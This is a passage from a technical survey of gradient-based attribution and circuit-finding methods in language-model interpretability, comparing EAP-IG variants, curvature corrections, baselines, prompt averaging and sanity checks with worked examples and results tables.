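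Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, change the path instead. For one connection in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path, so several of the five steps in EAP-IG added little. Their path starts at the clean activation. At each step it moves in the direction that brings the model's output closest, for a small move, to its output on the corrupted prompt. With 97.5% of connections cut, they compared the circuits on two tasks:

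| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Faithfulness, later year | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 s |

EAP-GP's gain on indirect objects is large, but it isn't clear that the gain comes from estimating removal effects better. The target doesn't change along a flat stretch of path, so such a stretch is not an error in itself. EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, which is correct only for a straight path. Its steps have a fixed length, so the path may not end at the corrupted activation. Completeness therefore no longer holds, and using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful.

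### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Averaging over a path multiplies the number of backward passes. RelP and GIM use only one, but replace some of the slopes in it.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. The coefficients follow a separate rule for each kind of operation:

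- In layer normalisation, the divisor counts as a constant, as in the example that gave −0.6.
- In a smooth activation function, the slope of the curve gives way to the ratio of output to input.
- Where the network multiplies two signals that depend on the same input, each receives half of the usual gradient.
- Linear layers pass the signal back as usual.

The rule for products avoids counting the same change twice. Edin and colleagues also use this rule, and illustrate it with a network that multiplies an input X = 3 by 4 and by 5, then multiplies the results to get 12 × 15 = 180. The slope at X = 3 is 120, so the gradient estimate for setting X to zero is −360. The true change is −180, so halving the estimate makes it exact.

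Halving the gradient works here only because the replacement is zero. If X instead falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 120, and the halved one predicts 60. Since attribution patching usually replaces an activation with its value from a similar prompt, halving could make the estimates for small changes less accurate. Whether it helps needs to be tested experimentally.

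Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their rules on 100 indirect-object prompts, using the logit difference. The table gives the correlation with exact activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | Running total | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
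| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP greatly improves the estimates for MLPs and takes no more passes than attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small, perhaps because the experiment used no special rule for attention. Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, still had correlations of only about 0.6. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the scores are the right size, since doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

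Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, uses the same rules for normalisation and products and adds one for attention self-repair. During the backward pass, it recalculates the attention weights with all the scores divided by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.496, 0.496 and 0.009, and the slope for the first score is 0.496 × 0.009 = 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the same product rises to 0.030. The first two positions still offset each other, but the third now has enough weight to keep the gradient from vanishing.

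On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a collection of circuit-finding tasks, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. The measure behind these scores also rewards leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely. On the benchmark's other measure, which penalises any departure from the full model, GIM and EAP-IG did about equally well. The results show that GIM separates helpful connections from harmful ones well, but they are weaker evidence that its circuits reproduce what the model does.

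### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang stay with single removals and estimate the error directly. For a component with several numbers, the true effect minus the gradient estimate is

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

Here δ is the list of changes in the component's activation, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the target with respect to that activation. To get δᵀHδ, we multiply each entry Hᵢⱼ by δᵢ and δⱼ and add the results. The last term, Φ(δ), is whatever remains. When the activation is a single number, the first term is the ½F″δ² from the first section.

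A head in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers at each position, so its Hessian has 4,096 entries. The correction requires only the *Hessian-vector product* Hδ, not the full Hessian. To compute Hδ, we run a backward pass to get the gradient g, take the dot product g · δ, and run a second backward pass from the result. We then multiply Hδ by δ again to get δᵀHδ. In Zhang and Wang's timings, the corrected estimate took about 2.8 times as long as the plain one.

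If the target is F = x²y and a component's activation (x, y) changes from (1, 2) to (0, 1), the target falls from 2 to 0, so the true effect is −2. The gradient g = (2xy, x²) is (4, 1) at the starting point, and the change in activation is δ = (−1, −1), so the linear estimate g · δ is −5. With δ held fixed, g · δ = −2xy − x², and the gradient of this expression at (1, 2) is (−6, −2). Its dot product with δ is 8, and the correction is half of that, or 4. The corrected estimate is −5 + 4 = −1.

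The correction has overshot, because the curvature also changes along the way. The *multi-step* version divides the change into K equal steps, calculates the gradient and curvature afresh at the start of each, and adds up the results:

| Estimate | Predicted change | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | −5 | 3 |
| One corrected step | −1 | 1 |
| Two corrected steps | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| Five corrected steps | −1.96 | 0.04 |

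The remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the path, the error after K steps is at most L‖δ‖³ / (6K²), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.

The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network. Zhang and Wang also tried correcting the estimates for neurons using only the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, which gave errors above 750%. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error arises in later layers, as they respond to the change in the neuron.

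A correction for single removals needs a separate product for each component, or at least for each one that seems worth correcting. Zhang and Wang describe extracting each component's correction from one joint product for all the components, but that mixes in interactions between them. If x and y in the example were separate components, the joint product would give x a correction of 3, although x's own curvature accounts for only 2. The other 1 comes from y changing at the same time.

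Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of their results, with integrated gradients moving one head at a time in ten steps:

| Model and task | Gradient | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
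| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run | 30.6% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 75.1% |

The five-step correction removed most of the error in the first two rows. In the third row, a single step doubled the error, the same overshoot as in the example but on a larger scale. No correction helped much on factual recall.

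Curvature alone doesn't easily explain that last failure. Integrated gradients along a single head's path should converge to the exact effect, yet ten steps still left an error of 63.9%. More steps may not help, because on Pythia-410M's indirect-object task the error was no lower with 35 steps than with 10. Either these paths are very uneven or the estimates and the exact measurements differ in some other way. Zhang and Wang don't settle which, so the extra computation of a higher-order method doesn't guarantee a corrected score.

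GIM was less accurate than the plain gradient in 12 of the 13 model and task combinations that Zhang and Wang tested. This is consistent with its success on the circuit benchmark, because GIM is designed to find faithful sets of connections and joint effects, while this test measures the effect of removing one head. In a smaller comparison in the same study, on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That comparison doesn't seem to be restricted to the top five heads, where GIM did badly.

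All these error rates are for the log-probability of the correct token, and they may not hold for other targets. In a check on 128 neurons in one layer, the gradient's error was 33% for the logit, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the log-probability. The correction reduced these to 9%, 12% and 15%.

### Flagging doubtful scores

The same product can show which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang's *reliability score* is the size of the curvature term relative to the gradient estimate:

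R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |gradient estimate|).

In the x²y example, the score is 8 / 10 = 0.8. The actual error is 3, or 0.6 times the estimate. A score near zero suggests the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate.

Head 4.11, which detects repeated words in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, shows where the reliability score is most useful. Its true effect was 0.765, which ranked 7th of 144 heads. The gradient estimated the effect at 0.174, which ranked 27th and left the head just outside a circuit of the usual 26 heads. Its reliability score was 1.32, and one corrected step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The correction recovered less than half of the missing effect but brought the head back into the circuit.

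The score was much less precise across Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang used a threshold of 0.3 to find estimates with errors above 50%. It caught 89% of them, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. In another of their analyses of this model, the same threshold flagged 7% of components, and correcting those reduced the median error by only a tenth. The right threshold therefore depends on the components and prompts, and a user should check it on a sample.

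The reliability score uses the slope and curvature at one point, so it can miss a sudden change further along the path. For the saturated S-curve, the score is about 3, which flags the estimate as unreliable. But one corrected step only moves the prediction from −0.015 to −0.059, while the true effect is −0.498. The backup head is a worse case because the target has no curvature at a = 4, so the score is zero even though the estimate of −4 is four times the true effect. Five corrected steps would give −1.6, because some of them start after the backup has become active.

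### Learning from a few exact measurements

Measuring a component's effect exactly also shows the error in its gradient estimate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues use these errors to correct the estimates for components they haven't measured. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on many components having errors with the same sign on a single prompt.

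The method sorts the components into eight equal groups by the size of their gradient scores, measures a few from each group, and adds the median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component. The rest of the measurements go to the components with the largest scores. If five sampled errors are −0.12, −0.10, −0.09, −0.08 and 1.50, the median is −0.09, so the estimate for each unmeasured component falls by 0.09. The mean is 0.22 because of the single outlier, and adding it would push most estimates the wrong way.

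With 256 measurements per layer, the method reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time measuring only the highest-scoring neurons. The target was the logit difference. On two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the method reduced the error by 11% to 24%.

The sample has to represent the components that remain unmeasured. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the highest-scoring components, which are unusual and have unusual errors, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on Gemma's indirect-object task.

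The correction helps less than these figures suggest if the user only wants a ranking. Adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate can't change their order, unless the user ranks by absolute value. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction is more useful when the sizes of the effects matter, for instance when adding up the effects of many small components.

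Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt. In a second version of the method, Zhang and colleagues measured some attention heads on earlier prompts and added each head's average error to its average score on new ones. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79%. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where their gradient scores were large, so the recorded errors were not typical. The correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. They estimate that the method must be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves as much computation as the measurements required.

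### From screening to measurement

Like Nanda, Kramár and colleagues screen components with gradients, then measure the top candidates in descending order of absolute score. Measurement rules out components with inflated scores. Important components that rank too low to be measured are a harder problem.

The reliability score can help recover some of these. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, Zhang and Wang corrected only the heads with a score above 0.1 and got 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the computation. Since the score is a ratio, it also flags components whose effects would be negligible even after correction, so it makes sense to sort the flagged components by their corrected estimates and measure the effects of those at the top. For keys and queries, the exact softmax from AtP* is worth using from the start because it takes little computation.

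Some runs should measure components that have neither a high score nor a flag. With 500 runs for 10,000 neurons, a reasonable split might be 300 for the highest scores, 100 for flagged neurons and 100 for a random sample of the rest. If the sample contains effects as large as those near the top of the ranking, the screening has failed on this task and more runs are needed. But a sample of 100 can easily miss a handful of important neurons among thousands.

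Kramár and colleagues use a more efficient check for this. They replace random sets of components together and compare the average effect of the sets that include a given component with the average of those that don't. The difference estimates that component's effect, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on the largest effect outside the top 1,024. The check assumes that effects roughly add up when several components change at once, which is not true of a head and its backup. Removing two components together and comparing the result with removing each alone can show whether one compensates for the other.

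## How far the ranking depends on baseline, prompts and averaging

Two people who use the same score and target and measure every component exactly can still get different rankings, because the effect of removing a component depends on what replaces it. A ranking for a whole behaviour also depends on which prompts they use and how they combine the results.

### What counts as absent

The baseline defines what it means for a component to be absent. Suppose the prompt is "The keys on the cabinet" and the target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Three components each directly add 1 to the target per unit of activation. X has the same activation on every prompt, Y responds to a noun followed by a phrase such as "on the cabinet", and Z responds to whether the subject is singular or plural.

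| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the prompt | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Average activation over ordinary text | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation on "The key on the cabinet" | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| Contribution compared with zero | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Contribution compared with the average | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Contribution compared with the other prompt | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each baseline ranks a different component first. The target is linear, so exact patching would give the same three rankings. Using the average as the baseline removes whatever a component does on every prompt, and using the other prompt removes everything the two sentences share. The other prompt is therefore the better baseline for explaining why the model chose a plural verb, but it would miss Y, which also favours "are" in this sentence.

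Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, scored edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using EAP-IG with three baselines. On the later-year task, average activations gave a circuit of 28 edges. Going by the overlaps they report, a corrupted prompt gave 16 edges, all among those 28. Averaging separately at each token position gave 33 edges, only 14 of which were among the 28. On verb agreement, the three baselines gave nearly the same circuit.

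A baseline can also vary in strength. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise.

Bau Lab's *Week 7* teaching notes list zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines for input words. In Bastings and colleagues' test, integrated gradients on BERT's logits found many more of the planted tokens with the mask token as the baseline than with zeros.

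### A baseline made by unlearning

The usual baseline for integrated gradients on images is all black. Dark pixels differ little from it, so they get low scores unless their gradients are very large. If two pixels have values of 0.05 and 0.9 and each has an average gradient of 2, they score 0.1 and 1.8 against the black baseline. With the same gradients and a white baseline, they would score −1.9 and −0.2.

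*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2025) gives an example in which attribution with a black baseline missed the dark hull of a boat. A blurred baseline worked badly on blurred images, and a noisy one gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

The UNI method builds a separate baseline for each picture. It first copies the network and moves the copy's weights one step in the direction that most increases the loss on that picture, which makes the copy less sure of the class. It then searches for a small change to the picture that makes the original network's probabilities match the copy's, as measured by KL divergence. The changed picture becomes the baseline for ordinary integrated gradients. The baseline therefore depends on the loss, which sets the direction of the weight step.

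On six image networks, confidence rose more steadily along the path from UNI's baseline than along the path from a black image. The rank correlation between position on the path and confidence was 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI and 0.28 to 0.88 for black. Some of this advantage comes from how UNI chooses its baseline, since it searches for a nearby picture with lower confidence. Choi and colleagues also removed random sets of pixels and correlated the fall in confidence with the pixels' total score. UNI did better than the black baseline on every network, but its correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18 in absolute value.

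UNI's baseline is also very close to the original picture. The search fixes the total length of the change at 0.25. If the change is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a standard picture, each value changes by less than 0.001. "Absent" then means that the network has become less confident, even though the object may still be plainly visible. The scores explain why the network is more confident on the original than on a near copy, not what would happen if part of the object disappeared.

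### Averaging over prompts

To rank components for a behaviour, researchers usually average scores over many prompts. A prompt's total effect is the difference in the target between its clean and corrupted versions. Suppose four prompts have total effects of 2, 2, 2 and 10. Component A helps a little on every prompt, B helps on two and hurts on two, and C matters on only one. D does nothing, so its scores are errors in the linear estimate.

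| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Signed average | Absolute average | Average share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| D | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.15 |

The signed average ranks C first because of a single prompt, and it gives both B and D a score of zero. The absolute average picks up B's effects, but it also ranks D above A, because errors that change sign look the same as effects that change sign. Measuring a few effects exactly would distinguish B from D, so it is worth keeping the scores for each prompt and checking any component whose two averages are far apart.

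Researchers combine the scores in different ways. Wu and colleagues average signed scores, then rank edges by the absolute value of the average. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) defines the EAP-IG score with an absolute value around it. If that absolute value is taken for each prompt before averaging, positive and negative scores wouldn't cancel, so two studies that both use EAP-IG may be ranking edges by different quantities.

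Prompt 4 dominates the signed average because its effects are large. When the target is a loss, the prompts with the largest gradients are often those the model gets wrong, because the gradient contains the factor 1 − p. Dividing each score by the prompt's total effect weights the prompts more equally, and A then ranks first.

This is only a partial remedy, because B's effects still largely cancel and a prompt with a very small total effect can dominate the average. If prompt 3 had a total effect of 0.1 instead of 2, the average shares would be 2.8 for A, 5.0 for B and −3.7 for D. D, which does nothing, would then rank above A by absolute value.

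Wu and colleagues found the same problem with faithfulness, which also divides by the total effect. On one verb-agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, but a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They trace these extreme values to prompts where the total effect is close to zero, and recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing. This prevents the extreme values but again gives the most weight to prompts with large effects.

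### How much circuits change between samples

Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. They computed exact effects for every edge in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object and later-year tasks, and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the estimate added variation.

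Averaging reduces this variation, but what remains can still change which edges a circuit includes. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts is half its mean, an average over 100 prompts has a typical error of 5%. Two edges with true averages of 1.00 and 0.98 would then be ranked in the wrong order 39% of the time, assuming independent errors. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges, so many are likely to lie close to any cut-off.

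To see how much whole circuits change, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. These are the averages for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on the indirect-object, later-year and verb-agreement tasks:

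| Source of variation | Jaccard index | Share of prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Resampling changed the circuits more than using new prompts did, which is surprising because the two should produce about the same variation in datasets of equal size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is steadier than its individual edges. The figure for paraphrases isn't fully comparable, because they didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

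They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the index averages more than 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This check needs little computation if the user has stored the scores for each prompt, because resampling them doesn't require rerunning the model.

The averaging method can matter more than the sample. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, taking the sum gave a circuit of 16 edges and taking the median gave one of 10. Judging by the reported overlaps, the two circuits shared at most three edges. Both disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer either. The indirect-object circuits in the same comparison also differed greatly, but this is less worrying because they had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

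### Weighting the steps along the path

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the variation between samples to a flaw in EAP-IG. The method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, as if the activation changed at a constant rate. But although the method blends the input embeddings in even steps, an activation deep in the network may change mostly during a few of those steps.

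Suppose the path has three steps. One edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the slope of the target is 1, 0 and 1. The edge adds 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67 to the target. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1.67 by the average slope of 0.67, which gives 1.11. A second edge rises by 1 at every step with a slope of 1/3, so its contribution and its EAP-IG score are both 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge higher, although the second contributes more.

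Their modified method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in activation during that step and adds up the products to get a score called *conductance*. This score gives the right answers here, 0.67 and 1, and Wu and colleagues prove that it ranks components correctly whenever the target is a sum of separate branches.

They compared the methods on the same three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Both methods used 200 steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether CEAP also helps with the usual five steps.

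### The same task in different words

A larger sample does not help if the model handles different wordings in different ways. Wu and colleagues found a circuit separately for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence pattern. There was substantial overlap within each group but almost none between them, so an average over both would produce a circuit that describes neither.

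Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased datasets, but they averaged over each whole dataset. These averages can be similar if each dataset contains a similar mixture of patterns, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with this.

Wu and colleagues also tried using one prompt's circuit on another. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the second prompt, the probability of the right verb forms in the full model was 0.12 higher than that of the wrong ones. The difference was 0.07 with the second prompt's own circuit and −0.22 with the first prompt's circuit.

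They conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the model the wrong way. However, everything outside the circuit takes its value from a corrupted prompt that calls for the other verb form, so a circuit that did nothing could also give a negative number. The example shows that the circuit didn't transfer, but not that it reversed the behaviour.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A circuit can be stable simply because the same parts rank highly for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

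Each task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 prompts. Counting prompts instead of averaging scores gives each prompt equal weight, which stops a few large gradients from dominating.

They measured consistency by *reuse*, the average share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they compared how far accuracy on a task fell when they deleted its own circuit and when they deleted the other tasks' circuits. The gap between the two is in percentage points:

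| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but hardly consistent. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP layers. Li and Subramani's conclusions also held when they used average activations instead of zeros, which matters because setting whole layers to zero might damage any task.

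Reuse was far lower for neurons than for larger components even when the lists contained only the top 1%, so the length of the lists alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Length could still lower reuse in the top 10% lists, because a tenth of the neurons in these models is more than 22,000, and many of them probably have tiny scores in a nearly random order.

The attribution method changed the circuits more than the task did. For heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. High overlap between samples is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains a particular behaviour, unless the circuit also differs from those for other tasks.

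### Gradients over paraphrases

Because corrupted prompts influence the ranking, another approach is to avoid them. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues introduce *Spectral Circuit Analysis*, which looks for what loss gradients have in common across prompts. They take 100 prompts for each task, write five paraphrases of each, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Averaging over the five paraphrases should weaken anything that depends only on wording.

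The method treats the attention heads in each layer as one block and the MLP weights as another. For each block, it uses *singular value decomposition* to find the main directions in the 100 averaged gradients, and keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' squared size.

Each component's score is the product of two numbers. The first measures how well the block's gradients agree across prompts. It is the length of the average gradient after each gradient is scaled to length 1, so it is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they cancel. The second is the component's share of the block's main directions, divided by the number of weights in the component. Suppose a block has two heads with one weight each, an agreement of 0.5 and a single main direction of (0.8, 0.6). The heads' shares are the squared entries, 0.64 and 0.36, so their scores are 0.32 and 0.18.

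On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the rankings were about as good as those from EAP-IG, or better. The user no longer has to design corrupted prompts that match the clean ones in length and form, except to test the result. Zhang and colleagues also compared the main directions across 12 tasks. Nine heads in the first three layers mattered for every task, while the heads specific to one task or a few related ones were mostly in the last five layers.

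The method relies on paraphrases having similar gradients, which held better for some tasks than others. Zhang and colleagues divided the average distance between paraphrases of one prompt by the average distance between different prompts. The ratio was 0.13 for simple verb agreement, 0.57 for indirect objects and 0.81 for questions about coloured objects.

Without a baseline, the score doesn't estimate the effect of removing a head. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the head supports the right answer or opposes it. Like gradient size, it also depends on the scale of the weights. For example, doubling the weights that produce a head's values and halving its output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but changes the gradients for both sets of weights.

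The ranking still depends on the loss. Zhang and colleagues differentiate a logit difference or a probability difference chosen for each task, so the user must decide which answers to compare. Choosing a different alternative answer would change the gradients. The method scales gradients to equal length only when it measures agreement, so prompts with large loss gradients have more influence on the main directions. If the loss were cross-entropy, the prompts the model predicts poorly would tend to determine which directions the method keeps.

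## Testing an attribution before relying on it

An attribution ranking can be wrong even if it comes from a sensible target and thousands of prompts. The quickest tests take a few extra backward passes and can show that a method's scores hardly depend on the network. Removing components takes many more runs but measures their effects directly. Comparing methods across several models and tasks takes the most work.

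### Randomising the network

If attribution scores explain what a network has learned, they should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which are attribution scores drawn as an image. They randomised the weights of Inception V3 block by block, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, which takes more computation, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

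Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. So did guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM. The maps from these last two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

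Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks, and the rank correlation with the original map reflected this similarity when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Multiplying by the input explains the outline. In an image of a handwritten digit, every black background pixel has a value of zero, so it scores zero in any network, and the absolute scores trace the digit whatever the weights are.

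Later work found that the results depend on details of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to random weights, but that the outcome depends on how the researcher draws those weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that it also depends on the images. In an ordinary photograph, the network should usually use the main object, which is also where the edges are, so a good map can look like an edge map. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test by highlighting the object that determined the label.

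The fact that guided backpropagation originally failed the test is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence in a method's favor, because it shows only that the scores depend on the weights. A method that ranked every component in the reverse of the correct order would also pass. The test is still worth running on a new method, since it takes one extra attribution per input and a clear failure is informative.

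### Shifted and perturbed inputs

Adebayo and colleagues mention two other early attacks on saliency maps, by Kindermans and colleagues and Ghorbani and colleagues. Kindermans and colleagues added the same constant m to every input and adjusted the first layer to cancel it. If a unit in that layer computes w · x + b, the adjusted unit receives x + m and has an offset of b − w · m, so the network's outputs and gradients stay the same.

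Gradient times input can still change. A black pixel with value 0 and gradient 3 scores 0 in the first network, but if m is 1, the same pixel has value 1 in the second network and scores 3. Integrated gradients also changes if the baseline stays at zero. If the baseline shifts with the input, m cancels and the scores stay the same. The test therefore reveals a hidden choice of baseline, which later work treats as a choice the user should make explicitly. Attribution patching passes the test because it uses the difference between two activations from the same network.

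Ghorbani and colleagues made small changes to an image that altered its attribution map but left the prediction unchanged. This can happen, for example, when the target is the larger of two pixel values. If the pixels are 1.00 and 0.99, the gradient is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Raising the second pixel by 0.02 reverses the gradients, although the target rises by only 0.01. Both sets of gradients are correct, so a map can be unstable even when it is calculated correctly. But neither pixel matters much alone, since setting either one to zero changes the target by at most 0.01, both before and after the increase.

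A quick way to check any gradient ranking is to add a little noise to the input or its embeddings, recompute the scores, and measure the exact removal effects of any components whose rank changes greatly. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the input, a method called SmoothGrad, makes them steadier, but they can still differ from the removal effects. The check also does not detect whether someone has altered the network by adding the same function to every logit, which can make the scores stable but misleading.

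### Removing components and comparing with chance

A user can test an attribution by removing the top-ranked components and seeing whether the behaviour disappears, or by keeping only those components and seeing whether it survives. The two tests can lead to different conclusions about a component. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, keeping only one of them shows that it is sufficient, but removing it has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour.

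Both forms need a comparison with random sets of the same size, because removing almost anything damages a network. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested written reasoning by scoring 120 combinations of model, task and measure with both an older benchmark, which has no random control, and their own method, which has one. The verdicts differed on 53 of them, and in 49 of those only the older benchmark gave a positive verdict. For one 70-billion-parameter model classifying news articles, removing the supposedly important steps gave a raw score of 0.96 out of 1, but those steps beat random ones only 36% of the time.

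For input words, their method keeps the top-scoring 20% of tokens and calculates

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (full score − score with no text).

The test also measures retention for 50 random sets of words and reports the *win rate*, the share of random sets that the explanation beats. In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a classifier gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty text, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. The win rate is 92%. If the other words are replaced with words from other texts instead of deleted, the score falls to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%. One such example proves little because a five-word sentence has only ten possible pairs of words, and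 Basu and Chakraborty averaged over 500 texts per dataset.

They tested seven language models on four English tasks, ranking tokens either by attention or by gradient. These are some of the win rates:

| Model, task and ranking | Words deleted | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, does one sentence follow from another, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, same task, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
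| Qwen 2.5, same task, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

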